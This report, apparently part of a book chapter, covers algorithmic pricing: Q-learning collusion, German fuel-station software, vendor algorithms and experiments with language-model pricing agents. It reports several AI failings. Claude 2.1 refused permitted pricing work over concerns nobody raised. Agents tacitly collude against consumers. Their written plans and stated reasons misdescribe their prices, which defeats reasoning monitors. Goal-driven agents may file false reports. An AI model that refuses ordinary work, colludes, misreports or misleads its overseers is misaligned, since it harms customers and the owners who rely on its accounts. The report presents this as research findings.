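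Agents do much worse when they have to notice a convention by themselves than when it is written down. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests whether they can tell which records a company relies on. In one question, a field in the customer database named the authoritative source, and Claude Fable 5.1 found it in every run. In two others, nothing named the right record. In one of these, the agent had to see that only one proposal's price guarantee covered the signing date. Twelve agents gave only one correct answer in 72 runs of these two questions. The strongest agents searched less on them than on any other question, as if they had found a plausible figure and stopped.

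Writing the convention down helps only if the agent follows it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under a long company handbook, found that the agents often ran a required check and then acted against its result.

### Using overrides to repair the rule

A company can also use the incomplete rule and let the buyer correct it. For each order, the software would log the stock, the rule's recommendation, the buyer's final number, her reason and what sold. If "landlord called" keeps appearing beside increases that turn out to be right, the company has found the missing input. It can then start recording the calls and change the rule to 90 − stock, plus 20 if the landlord has called. The new rule reproduces all six of her orders in the landlord story.

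The company can also use the log to apply the one-half test to each kind of override. The car-parts retailer would keep overrides on growing products and restrict them on mature ones. But merchants don't override at random, and when they override, nobody sees what the tool's decision would have earned. If the stakes are low enough, the cleanest remedy is to ignore a random fraction of overrides for a while and compare the results with those of the overrides that took effect.

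An unanswered recommendation in the log is harder to interpret, because the hotel manager may have disagreed with it or may not have looked at it. In an earlier paper, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022), Garcia and colleagues nonetheless used managers' delays in adjusting prices to help estimate how bookings respond to price.

Once exceptions accumulate, the company could refit the whole rule or keep the old one and add to it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tests the second approach for organisations that share a published rule, such as a standard for the voltages at which electronic parts may fly. Each organisation also has private test records showing that the rule is wrong for some items. A program searches for exceptions and adopts one only if the evidence is strong enough. With 30 records per organisation, it scored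 96.6%, against 91.7% for the unchanged rule and 84.0% for a program that started from an empty rule. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the test cases came from the same family of exceptions that it searches, and the program that started from an empty rule also lacked the evidence check.

The paper also proves that a table of exceptions, used alongside the published rule, makes the same decisions as the paper's neural network. For the kettles, the buyer could read this table, which would have one line.

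## Pricing policies learned by trial and error

A company can fit a rule to old decisions only if it has old decisions worth copying. Without them, it can use reinforcement learning, as with the execution policies for large share orders. But a pricing program may face a competitor's program that is also learning, so each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve.

### A table of prices and values

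Much of the research on learned pricing uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, here the prices that the sellers charged last time, and a column for each action, here a price the program could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes it picks one at random to learn about prices it has rarely tried.

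After each period, the program revises only the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest entry in the new state's row. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

Take the two shops from the section on repricers. Each earns $360 a week if both charge $6, and a shop that cuts its price to $4.50 earns $405 that week. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. In the row for "both charged $6 last week", suppose the entry for $6 is 7,200 (the discounted value of earning $360 every week) and the entry for $4.50 is 7,250. The program therefore cuts its price and earns $405. But the other shop has tended to answer cuts with cuts, so the best entry in the next row is only 6,800. The new entry for $4.50 is

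0.85 × 7,250 + 0.15 × (405 + 0.95 × 6,800) ≈ 7,192

which is below 7,200. The next time both shops have charged $6, the program will charge $6 again, unless it is experimenting. It has stopped undercutting because one number fell by 58, and nothing in its code mentions undercutting.

### Two programs in one market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs learn to set prices in a simulated market. Each program priced for one of two firms selling similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. One-shot competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, based only on both firms' prices in the last period. Its table had 3,375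 entries, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices.

The programs started by setting prices at random and did so less and less often. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of a random price was still about 14% after 500,000 periods. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

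To measure the outcome, they used a profit index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the two-shop market, competitive profit is $320 and monopoly profit is $360, so a profit of $354 gives an index of 0.85. The index can make prices look closer to the monopoly level than they are, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. Both shops could earn $354 by charging about $5.23, which is only three-fifths of the way from the competitive price of $4 to the monopoly price of $6.

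Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, and the average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. The table shows the results of changing other features of their main version.

| Version | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Main version, two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's costs a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
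| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Future profit heavily discounted (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

The last row is a check on the others. If programs give little weight to future profits, the threat of a price war can't deter price cuts, and prices should be close to competitive. An index of 0.16 is close, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted one would give about 0.12.

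### Finding the strategy by forcing a price cut

Economists consider high prices collusive only if they are supported by a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues could not find such a scheme by reading the program's code, which contained the update formula and a schedule for experimenting but no rule for responding to a competitor. They could see from the finished tables what each program would charge in all 225 states. But the tables differed from run to run, and even when the researchers averaged only the runs that had settled on the same prices, they found no recognisable pattern apart from the high price itself and lower prices in other states.

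Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned to. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

When both programs had settled at 1.78, for instance, and one was forced to cut its price, the other dropped to about 1.54 whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut, the program that had been forced to make it also lowered its price further, so both were charging less than the price set by the cut. This is good evidence of punishment, because a system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

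### Long training and familiar opponents

In a typical version, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits rose well before the programs had finished learning, and that firms can train a program on a computer in seconds before using it.

Training in advance helps only if the lessons carry over to a new opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with opponents they had not trained with, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. The reply therefore answers part of the objection, because advance training shortens the learning, but the programs still have to do some of it in the real market, at the firms' expense. Calvano and colleagues left algorithms that learn faster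 than Q-learning to later research.

They also concede that their programs were alike, which may make coordination easier. The version with unequal costs doesn't settle this, because the firms differ but still use the same learning method.

The market was also artificial. The experiments added complications one at a time and did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. If a shop finds a cheaper supplier and lowers its price, a competitor can't easily tell this from an attempt to take its customers. Programs that punish every price cut might then start price wars even when no firm had tried to take another's customers.

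### High prices without threats

Some critics accept that learning programs charge high prices but doubt that threats are the reason. A program that explores badly may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. According to Calvano and colleagues, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that programs with no memory, which can't punish rivals, restricted output even more than programs with memory, a result that looks more like a failure to learn than collusion.

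Calvano and colleagues checked for such failures by working out the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the runs, both programs were already playing best replies along the path that prices took. Across all runs, the average loss from not playing a best reply was about 0.2%. The profit index was 0.854 in the runs where both programs played best replies and 0.849 overall. If mistakes had caused the high prices, prices should have been lower in the runs without mistakes.

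Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later showed that the design of the learning algorithm affects how far prices rise. In response, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore, and that those that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

An experiment from September 2026 supports the critics on one point: prices can rise in this kind of market even when punishment is impossible. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, registered their main prediction and analysis before the first run. They used the same two-firm market with 33 possible prices. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table in effect set the price. (Agents that price from a prompt are the subject of the next section.)

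Four agents traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs, each agent kept the same partner. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled the pairs at random, on average every 50 rounds. They also varied whether an agent could see its competitor's prices and whether it could send messages.

Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all 20 matched pairs of runs. The price the agents settled on rose by 17% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, or about 0.08 on a competitive price of 1.47. A plain Q-learning program showed the same effect in 25 further sets of runs.

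The effect was just as large when the competitor's prices were hidden. The index then averaged 0.53 for agents with a lasting partner and 0.23 for reshuffled ones, while pricing at random would give 0.38. These agents couldn't punish a price cut because they couldn't see it. In 80% of the tests on lasting pairs, one agent could have profited immediately by cutting its price, and the other would not have responded. This breakdown was not part of the registered plan. A regulator would miss these high prices by looking only for punishment, but would find most of them by looking for profitable price cuts that the programs weren't making.

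Arslan and colleagues suspect that learning links the two agents' estimates. When one tries a high price and both do well, each raises its estimate for the price it was charging, so the estimates rise together. This should happen only between agents that keep meeting. With only two agents in the market, reshuffling always returns the same partner, and the difference between lasting and reshuffled pairs did disappear. But only about half of the predictions they drew from this account were correct in direction. An agent that meets several competitors may also simply learn the best reply to their average, which is more competitive.

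When agents could see each other's prices, the effect had shrunk to 0.15 by the end of training and was not distinguishable from zero. The registered test for punishment was inconclusive and had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

They also found a problem with using forced price cuts as evidence of punishment. A seller with no strategy will often lower its price after a competitor does, because that is its most profitable reply. Such replies accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment when the agent could detect the cut. This problem seems less damaging to the 2020 result of Calvano and colleagues. An ordinary reply to a small cut would be small, but their programs reacted about as strongly to small cuts as to large ones.

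Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop a program that gave up easy profits. That is plausible if somebody checks whether the program is doing so. But a firm that can't read its pricing policy and sees profits above the competitive level may have no reason to look for a price cut that would raise them further.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time since August 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price reports to study what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

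Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) had no list of which gasoline stations used pricing software, because firms rarely disclose this, as they explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. They inferred adoption from the prices instead. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the method. For each station, the researchers measured the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to competitors, and how its prices responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They found the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

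Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If headquarters subsidises the software, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to its own manager or neighbourhood. The results could still be misleading if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

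Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by about 15% on average. But the published paper finds an increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained too.

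The size of the increase is less certain than this pattern. Estimates for markets where every station adopted range from 28% in an early abstract from Assad to almost 40% in Clark and Ershov. A later draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives 38%, and a notice for a talk by Ershov at the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gives 30%. The markets and methods differ somewhat between versions. The 2021 draft, for example, used three measures of pricing behaviour and classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

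That draft also tests for signs of learning. Margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Immediate matching could also come from a written rule, such as those in the repricing dashboards. The delay is better evidence of learning, although managers may also have needed a year to find good settings. Nobody outside the software companies has seen the programs, so the data can show that competition weakened but not that a program learned to weaken it.

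### Renting the rule from a vendor

Many of the stations may also have used pricing software from the same company, a2i Systems. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted it, though Clark and Ershov can't observe which program any station used. A seller who rents software may be unable to read its pricing rule, and the vendor who designed it may, like the repricing companies, gain from higher prices. The German Monopolies Commission warned of this in 2018.

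Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, model this situation and reach a different conclusion. The vendor in their model can see how strong demand is in each part of the market, but the sellers can't. It designs the algorithm to maximize its licence fees and has no collusive agreement with anyone. It could add a supracompetitive markup, but it earns more by leaving the average price at the competitive level.

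To see why, suppose there are many shops like the one in the earlier example, each selling in several neighbourhoods. Demand is strong in half of the neighbourhoods, where the 120 in the demand formula becomes 150, and weak in the other half, where it becomes 90. A shop that can't tell the neighbourhoods apart charges $4 everywhere. The most a vendor can charge is the difference between what a subscriber earns and what a shop would earn by not subscribing and charging one price.

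| Recommended prices (weak, strong) | Subscriber's profit | Profit from staying out | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, $5.00 | $340.00 | $320.00 | $20.00 |
| $2.50, $5.50 | $342.50 | $320.00 | $22.50 |
| $3.50, $6.50 | $372.50 | $361.25 | $11.25 |

The top row gives the prices the shops would reach by competing if they could all see demand. In the middle row, the vendor makes prices respond more strongly to demand, which raises its fee. Adding another dollar to both prices makes subscribers $30 better off, but it makes staying out $41.25 more profitable because an outsider can undercut everyone else, so the vendor's fee halves.

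The middle row assumes that subscribers follow the recommendations. A single shop would earn slightly more by charging about $5.13 when the software recommends $5.50, and about $2.88 when it recommends $2.50. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor prevents shops from deviating by threatening to refuse them future service. The more the shops value future profit, the more strongly the vendor can make prices respond to demand.

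Their result depends on what buyers know. In the model, sellers observe the algorithm before they decide whether to pay for it, and they correctly judge what they would earn without it. Clark and Ershov note that real developers disclose little about how their algorithms work. A shop that can't read the rule might just compare its profit before and after everyone subscribed. It would see a gain of $22.50 with the middle row's prices and $52.50 with the bottom row's, and might pay more for the software with the markup. The higher average margins at German stations also don't fit a vendor that leaves the average price alone. (Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained him, and that no one connected with the litigation funded the study.)

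In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) assume instead that the vendor designs its algorithm to maximise the joint profit of clients who are colluding. Clients are most tempted to undercut when demand is high, so the algorithm hides how high it is. Suppose customers buy s − p units at price p and the goods cost nothing to produce, so the monopoly price is s/2. If the algorithm reports only that s is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and recommends $6 in both cases, customers pay $1 more than the monopoly price of $5 when s is 10.

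Price records could help distinguish the two kinds of vendor. If the vendor is the kind Harrington and Ortner model, prices should rise more steeply with demand than they would under competition. If it is the kind Sugaya and Wolitzky model, prices should stop rising once demand passes a threshold, at least in the simplest version of their model. Sugaya and Wolitzky think the limited evidence on RealPage's rent-setting software seems consistent with their model.

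## Agents instructed in ordinary language

A language model agent can set a price in its first period from a paragraph of instructions that a shop owner typed in a few minutes, whereas Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of practice periods before their prices settle. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists the ability to work from ordinary instructions in many settings as one reason language models are plausible candidates for real pricing work.

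*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that already use generative AI pricing tools. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. Keppo, Li and colleagues think such deployments are too recent to have produced much public data, so the evidence on how these agents compete comes mainly from simulated markets.

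The owner's paragraph gives the agent incomplete instructions. "Make as much profit as you can in the long run" doesn't specify whether to follow a competitor's price cut, how far, or for how long. Repricing software needs a setting for each of these, but a language model returns a price without them. Its training then determines how it handles these choices, and the owner may never learn that the instructions left them open.

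### What goes in and what comes out

In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agent gets a new prompt in every period. The prompt contains the goal, the cost of a unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also contains two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the agent wrote in the previous period. The agent returns its thoughts, new contents for both files, and a price. The prompt omits how demand depends on prices and the fact that the competitor is also a program.

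*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts four firms with different language models into one market and uses a similarly short mandate. The agent is the pricing manager of Firm A, and its goal is the highest cumulative profit over the long run. The mandate also gives the cost, the permitted price range and the number of firms, but no part of a repricing rule.

The files matter because the model has no memory between periods. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for a monopolist, it found the best price in all 12 runs. When they erased both files after every period, it succeeded in only 6 runs, and when they kept either one, it succeeded in 11 or 12. The agent therefore works partly from instructions it writes itself, which an owner who rereads only the original instructions will not see.

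The agents' files are also an unreliable guide to the prices they set. Fish and colleagues print an example prompt from the tenth period of a game. In the ninth period, the agent had written a plan to continue pricing 25 to 50 cents below the competitor. In the same period it set a price of $1.80, five cents below the competitor's last price of $1.85. It had also undercut the competitor's last price by exactly five cents in each of the two periods before. A reader relying on the plan would expect a discount at least five times as large.

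### Two wordings of one goal

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in the two-firm market from the Q-learning studies, where competition leads to a price of about 1.47 and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. They chose GPT-4 (version 0613) because it was the only one of five models that found the most profitable price for a monopolist. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. In one, it objected that pricing advice could take advantage of consumers, although the prompt did not mention this concern.

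Every prompt in the main experiment stated that the top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The rest of the opening paragraph came in two versions:

- The profit wording asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies, but to avoid anything that would undermine profitability.
- The volume wording asked it to explore many strategies, including risky or aggressive ones for gathering data, and to keep in mind that charging less than the competitor typically sells more. It was to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

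Neither version mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars. Both sellers used the same wording and could communicate only through their prices. (Fish and colleagues note that in an experiment by the company Andon Labs, language models with other ways to communicate used them to collude.) Each wording had 21 runs of 300 periods, and the results below are averages over the last 50 periods.

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and brought total profits close to what a single owner would earn. With the volume wording, the average price was 1.69 and each firm earned 28.6 per period. Each firm would have earned 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under single ownership. Both price and profit were about halfway between the competitive and single-owner levels.

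The volume wording, unlike the profit wording, reminded agents that charging less than a competitor typically sells more. Fish and colleagues asked new agents with each prompt whether this was true, and both kinds answered yes 20 times out of 20. The reminder was therefore nothing new to GPT-4, yet prices were lower with the volume wording. The two prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which phrases made the difference.

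An owner's guess about what a phrase will do can easily be wrong. In a third version, Fish and colleagues kept the volume wording but replaced the long-run goal with an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, practically the same as before, although the Q-learning programs that discounted future profit heavily had charged lower prices. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the model give it more weight.

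When one seller used the profit wording and the other the volume wording, prices again stayed above the competitive level. The seller with the profit wording charged more and earned less than its competitor.

Agents show the same sensitivity when they buy. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. In one prompt, the researchers reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and so higher profits when they win. In the other, they reminded them that higher bids are more likely to win. The average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first prompt and 0.6% with the second.

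Because GPT-4 is an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, at a high reasoning setting. Prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs, still well above the competitive level, but the newer model earned less profit than GPT-4 had with the same wording. Its average profit was 27.2 and its median 29.2, so a few low-profit runs probably pulled the average down. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in several Claude and Gemini models.

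### Planting a sentence about price wars

The agents' plans may explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. They measured 221 of these as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

That is a tiny share of the text, and the relationship is a correlation. To test for a cause, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished game, changed the agent's notes, and asked for the price again, which they could never do with human managers. They replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, such as advice against drastic price drops, and erased the insights. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they used sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices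 fell by 0.038.

The researchers erased the insights in both versions, so the erasure itself can't explain the 0.077 difference in price between them. That difference has to come from the planted sentences, which shows that the text in the notes affects the price. The text probably explains only part of the markup, since the price was still about 0.22 above the competitive level with the volume wording.

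The planted warnings affected agents with the profit wording less (0.020) than agents with the volume wording (0.058). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the profit wording already makes the model tend to avoid price wars, even when its plans don't mention them. If so, a search of the plans for "price war" would miss most of the effect.

It is less clear whether the agents would fight a price war. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, agents given the profit wording cut theirs by an average of 1 cent in the next period, and eventually by about 2 cents if the competitor's price stayed low. With the volume wording, the first response was only 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. But the market's demand formula implies that a seller who cared only about the current period's profit would cut its price by about 4 cents in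 response to a 10-cent cut. The agents responded by less than that, so their responses are weak evidence of punishment. They may have been avoiding a price war even though their competitors would have responded only weakly to a price cut.

Fish and colleagues can't say what in the training produced this caution, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's outputs to particular documents. They think it's plausible that models learn collusive pricing from public material on antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own. Each new case would then add to the training data.

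The planted sentences show that written reasons influence prices. They don't show that the agent writes down all of its reasons. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that collusive pricing and the faithfulness of the stated reasoning come apart, so monitoring the reasoning is not enough on its own. Asking the model directly is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. (The next section deals with what models do when the request itself is dishonest.)

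### Different patience and different data

In most of these experiments, an agent competes with a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues argue that real competitors differ from one another, and that some of these differences should make high prices hard to sustain.

The two-shop market from the earlier sections shows why. Each shop earns $360 a week if both charge $6, and $320 if both charge $4. A shop that cuts its price to $4 while the other stays at $6 earns $400 that week. Suppose both charge $4 forever after that. If the shop values each dollar of next week's profit at δ dollars today, keeping the price at $6 is worth 360/(1 − δ), and cutting it is worth 400 + 320δ/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth more when δ is below 0.5, so the price falls if even one shop is that impatient.

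Poor information has a similar effect. If the other shop notices a price cut only with probability ρ, then in the model by Keppo and colleagues δ must be at least 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ at 0.25, a shop would need a δ of at least 0.8 to keep from cutting its price.

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions in the same market as Fish and colleagues, mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. They made an agent patient or impatient by setting δ to 0.95 or 0 in its prompt. To create unequal data access, they hid the competitor's past prices from one of two patient agents. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, then repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. The percentages in the table compare the average price with the competitive price of 1.47.

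| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, one without the other's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| Both patient, told not to collude | | 1.04 (−29%) |

With the DeepSeek model, a difference in patience between agents cuts the price increase by more than half, and unequal data access cuts it by two-thirds. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile.

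GPT-5-mini lowers its prices in the same situations, but "fragile" describes the result poorly. All three of its combinations with at least one patient agent charge more than 1.92, the price a single owner would choose. If both sellers charge the average price, two patient agents earn about 24 each per period, hardly more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing, because their price is too high. The pair with different patience earns about 33 each, close to the maximum of 33.8. Customers pay less when the agents differ in patience, but the sellers also earn more because their price is closer to 1.92.

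Adding sellers also lowers prices, but they stay further above the competitive level than reported. Three patient DeepSeek agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and five had reached 1.51 by the last period without settling. Keppo and colleagues report the five-seller price as 3% above the competitive level, but they measure every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With five sellers and the same demand formula, the competitive price would be about 1.31, so the agents were still about 15% above it. The three agents' price of 2.00 is exactly what a single owner of all three firms would charge, although they may have settled on it because it is a round number.

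When Keppo and colleagues paired the model with a less capable version less than half its size, the price was 1.78, almost the same as between equally capable models, but the agents took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually came to follow it.

Prices fell further when the agent faced a different kind of program. They averaged only 2% above the competitive level against a Q-learning program that had finished training, and 8% above it against one that was still learning. Neither pair settled within 1,000 periods. If the German petrol stations used compatible kinds of pricing software, this fits the evidence that their margins in small markets rose only when every station had adopted such software.

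Each run stopped once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. The experiments therefore show that agents reach high prices but give little evidence of how long those prices would last.

### An instruction not to collude

For the last row of the table, Keppo and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy and instructed the agents to avoid collusion, without specifying how. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents then charged 1.04 for a product that cost 1.00 per unit to make. At that price, each firm earns about a tenth of what it would earn by competing normally.

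The instruction "Don't collude" eliminated high prices, but GPT-5-mini then priced below the ordinary competitive level, which in this market leaves each seller a markup of 0.47. The instruction doesn't specify a price, and the model chose one that gave up nearly all of the profit. It did much the same without the instruction when its δ was 0, which means that only the current period's profit counts. Such an agent should charge about 1.47 against a competitor of the same kind, but GPT-5-mini charged 1.05.

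When one of two patient agents couldn't see the other's prices, the same instruction instead led to an average of 1.44, close to normal competition. An owner who tested the instruction in only one of these settings would misjudge its effect.

Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would want to add such an instruction, and firms have good reason not to, because it lowers their profits. A regulator would also struggle to verify that firms were using it. A more precise instruction, such as telling the agent to choose the most profitable price given the competitor's current one, might work better, but each such addition makes the prompt more like a written rule.

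### The same goal in a different format

An owner can change an agent's prices without changing its goal. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, set up a market in which two firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Each unit costs the firms 0.10, no customer pays more than 0.36, and competition should keep the price between 0.10 and about 0.13.

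They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two formats that described the goal in the same profit-oriented terms. In the first, which followed Fish and colleagues, the agent saw the last 100 periods, including the competitor's prices, and named one price each period. In the second, it saw only a summary of how each of its own prices had performed, and it returned a probability for each of 21 prices. Software then used those probabilities to draw prices for the next 50 periods.

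The sellers captured 85% of the gap between the cost and the most that customers would pay with the first format, and 5% with the second. Nothing in the stated goals explained the difference.

Bichler and colleagues looked for the reason by returning to the market used by Fish and colleagues and changing parts of the first format separately. They measured prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the single owner's price). Limiting the agent to 21 prices, or asking it for probabilities, left prices near 1. Hiding the competitor's prices roughly halved the score, as did replacing the list with a summary. The complete second format lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely in the versions that changed the agent's information, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

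The agents' notes changed with the information they received. When agents saw the full list with the competitor's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the competitor, whichever form of answer they had to give. When they saw a summary without the competitor's prices, 3% to 6% did. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes as traces of behaviour because stated reasons can be incomplete or wrong, but here the notes are consistent with the agents' prices.

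The effect of showing a pricing agent its competitor's prices depends on which agent it competes against. In single runs, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent in the first format with one that used summaries and probabilities but priced every period. When both saw the other's prices, the first agent kept its price at the ceiling of 0.36. The second matched it in two-thirds of the last 100 periods and went one step lower in the rest, which earned it 66% of the profit. When the second agent couldn't see the first one's prices, the average market price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices kept working, and it earned 71% of the profit with less information than its competitor.

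The number of sellers had no simple effect either. Three agents in the first format averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, while four stayed at the ceiling from period 74. With a mixture of formats, three sellers ended close to the competitive price. One run of each is too few to overturn Keppo and colleagues' results on larger markets, but it suggests that counting sellers is a poor substitute for testing the agents that will compete.

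A seller may want an agent instructed in ordinary language even if it doesn't raise prices. One such agent had a neutral prompt, saw only summaries of its own results, and revised its probabilities every 25 periods. In ten runs against each of four standard learning programs, it earned 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting programs that were still exploring high prices.

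An agent in the first format had a quite different effect when it competed against a short written rule. The rule raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without one. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Customers split evenly between sellers with equal prices, so the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

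The agent did worst against a program that used the agent's visible prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. That program, which uses a method called coin betting, priced one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

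## How the form of an instruction changes what people ask for

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the instructions and measured what the agents did. The form of an instruction can also affect the person who writes it. Suppose a supplier pays a shop a rebate for selling 500 kettles in a quarter, and the shop has sold 430. If the owner fills in the sales report herself, she has to type a false number to get the rebate. If she writes a rule for her software, the rule has to include something like "if sales are below 500, report 500". But if she tells an agent to get as much as it can out of supplier rebates, the supplier may receive the same false report even though she never asked for one.

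*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to state it explicitly.

### Ten die rolls

Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

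In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a program report for them, and each group instructed it differently:

- With explicit rules, participants wrote down which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six.
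- With a goal, they set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they reported every roll accurately, set rules that did so, picked the accurate examples, or turned the dial all the way to accuracy.

| Who or what reported | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
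| The participant | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program with explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program with chosen training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program with a goal dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

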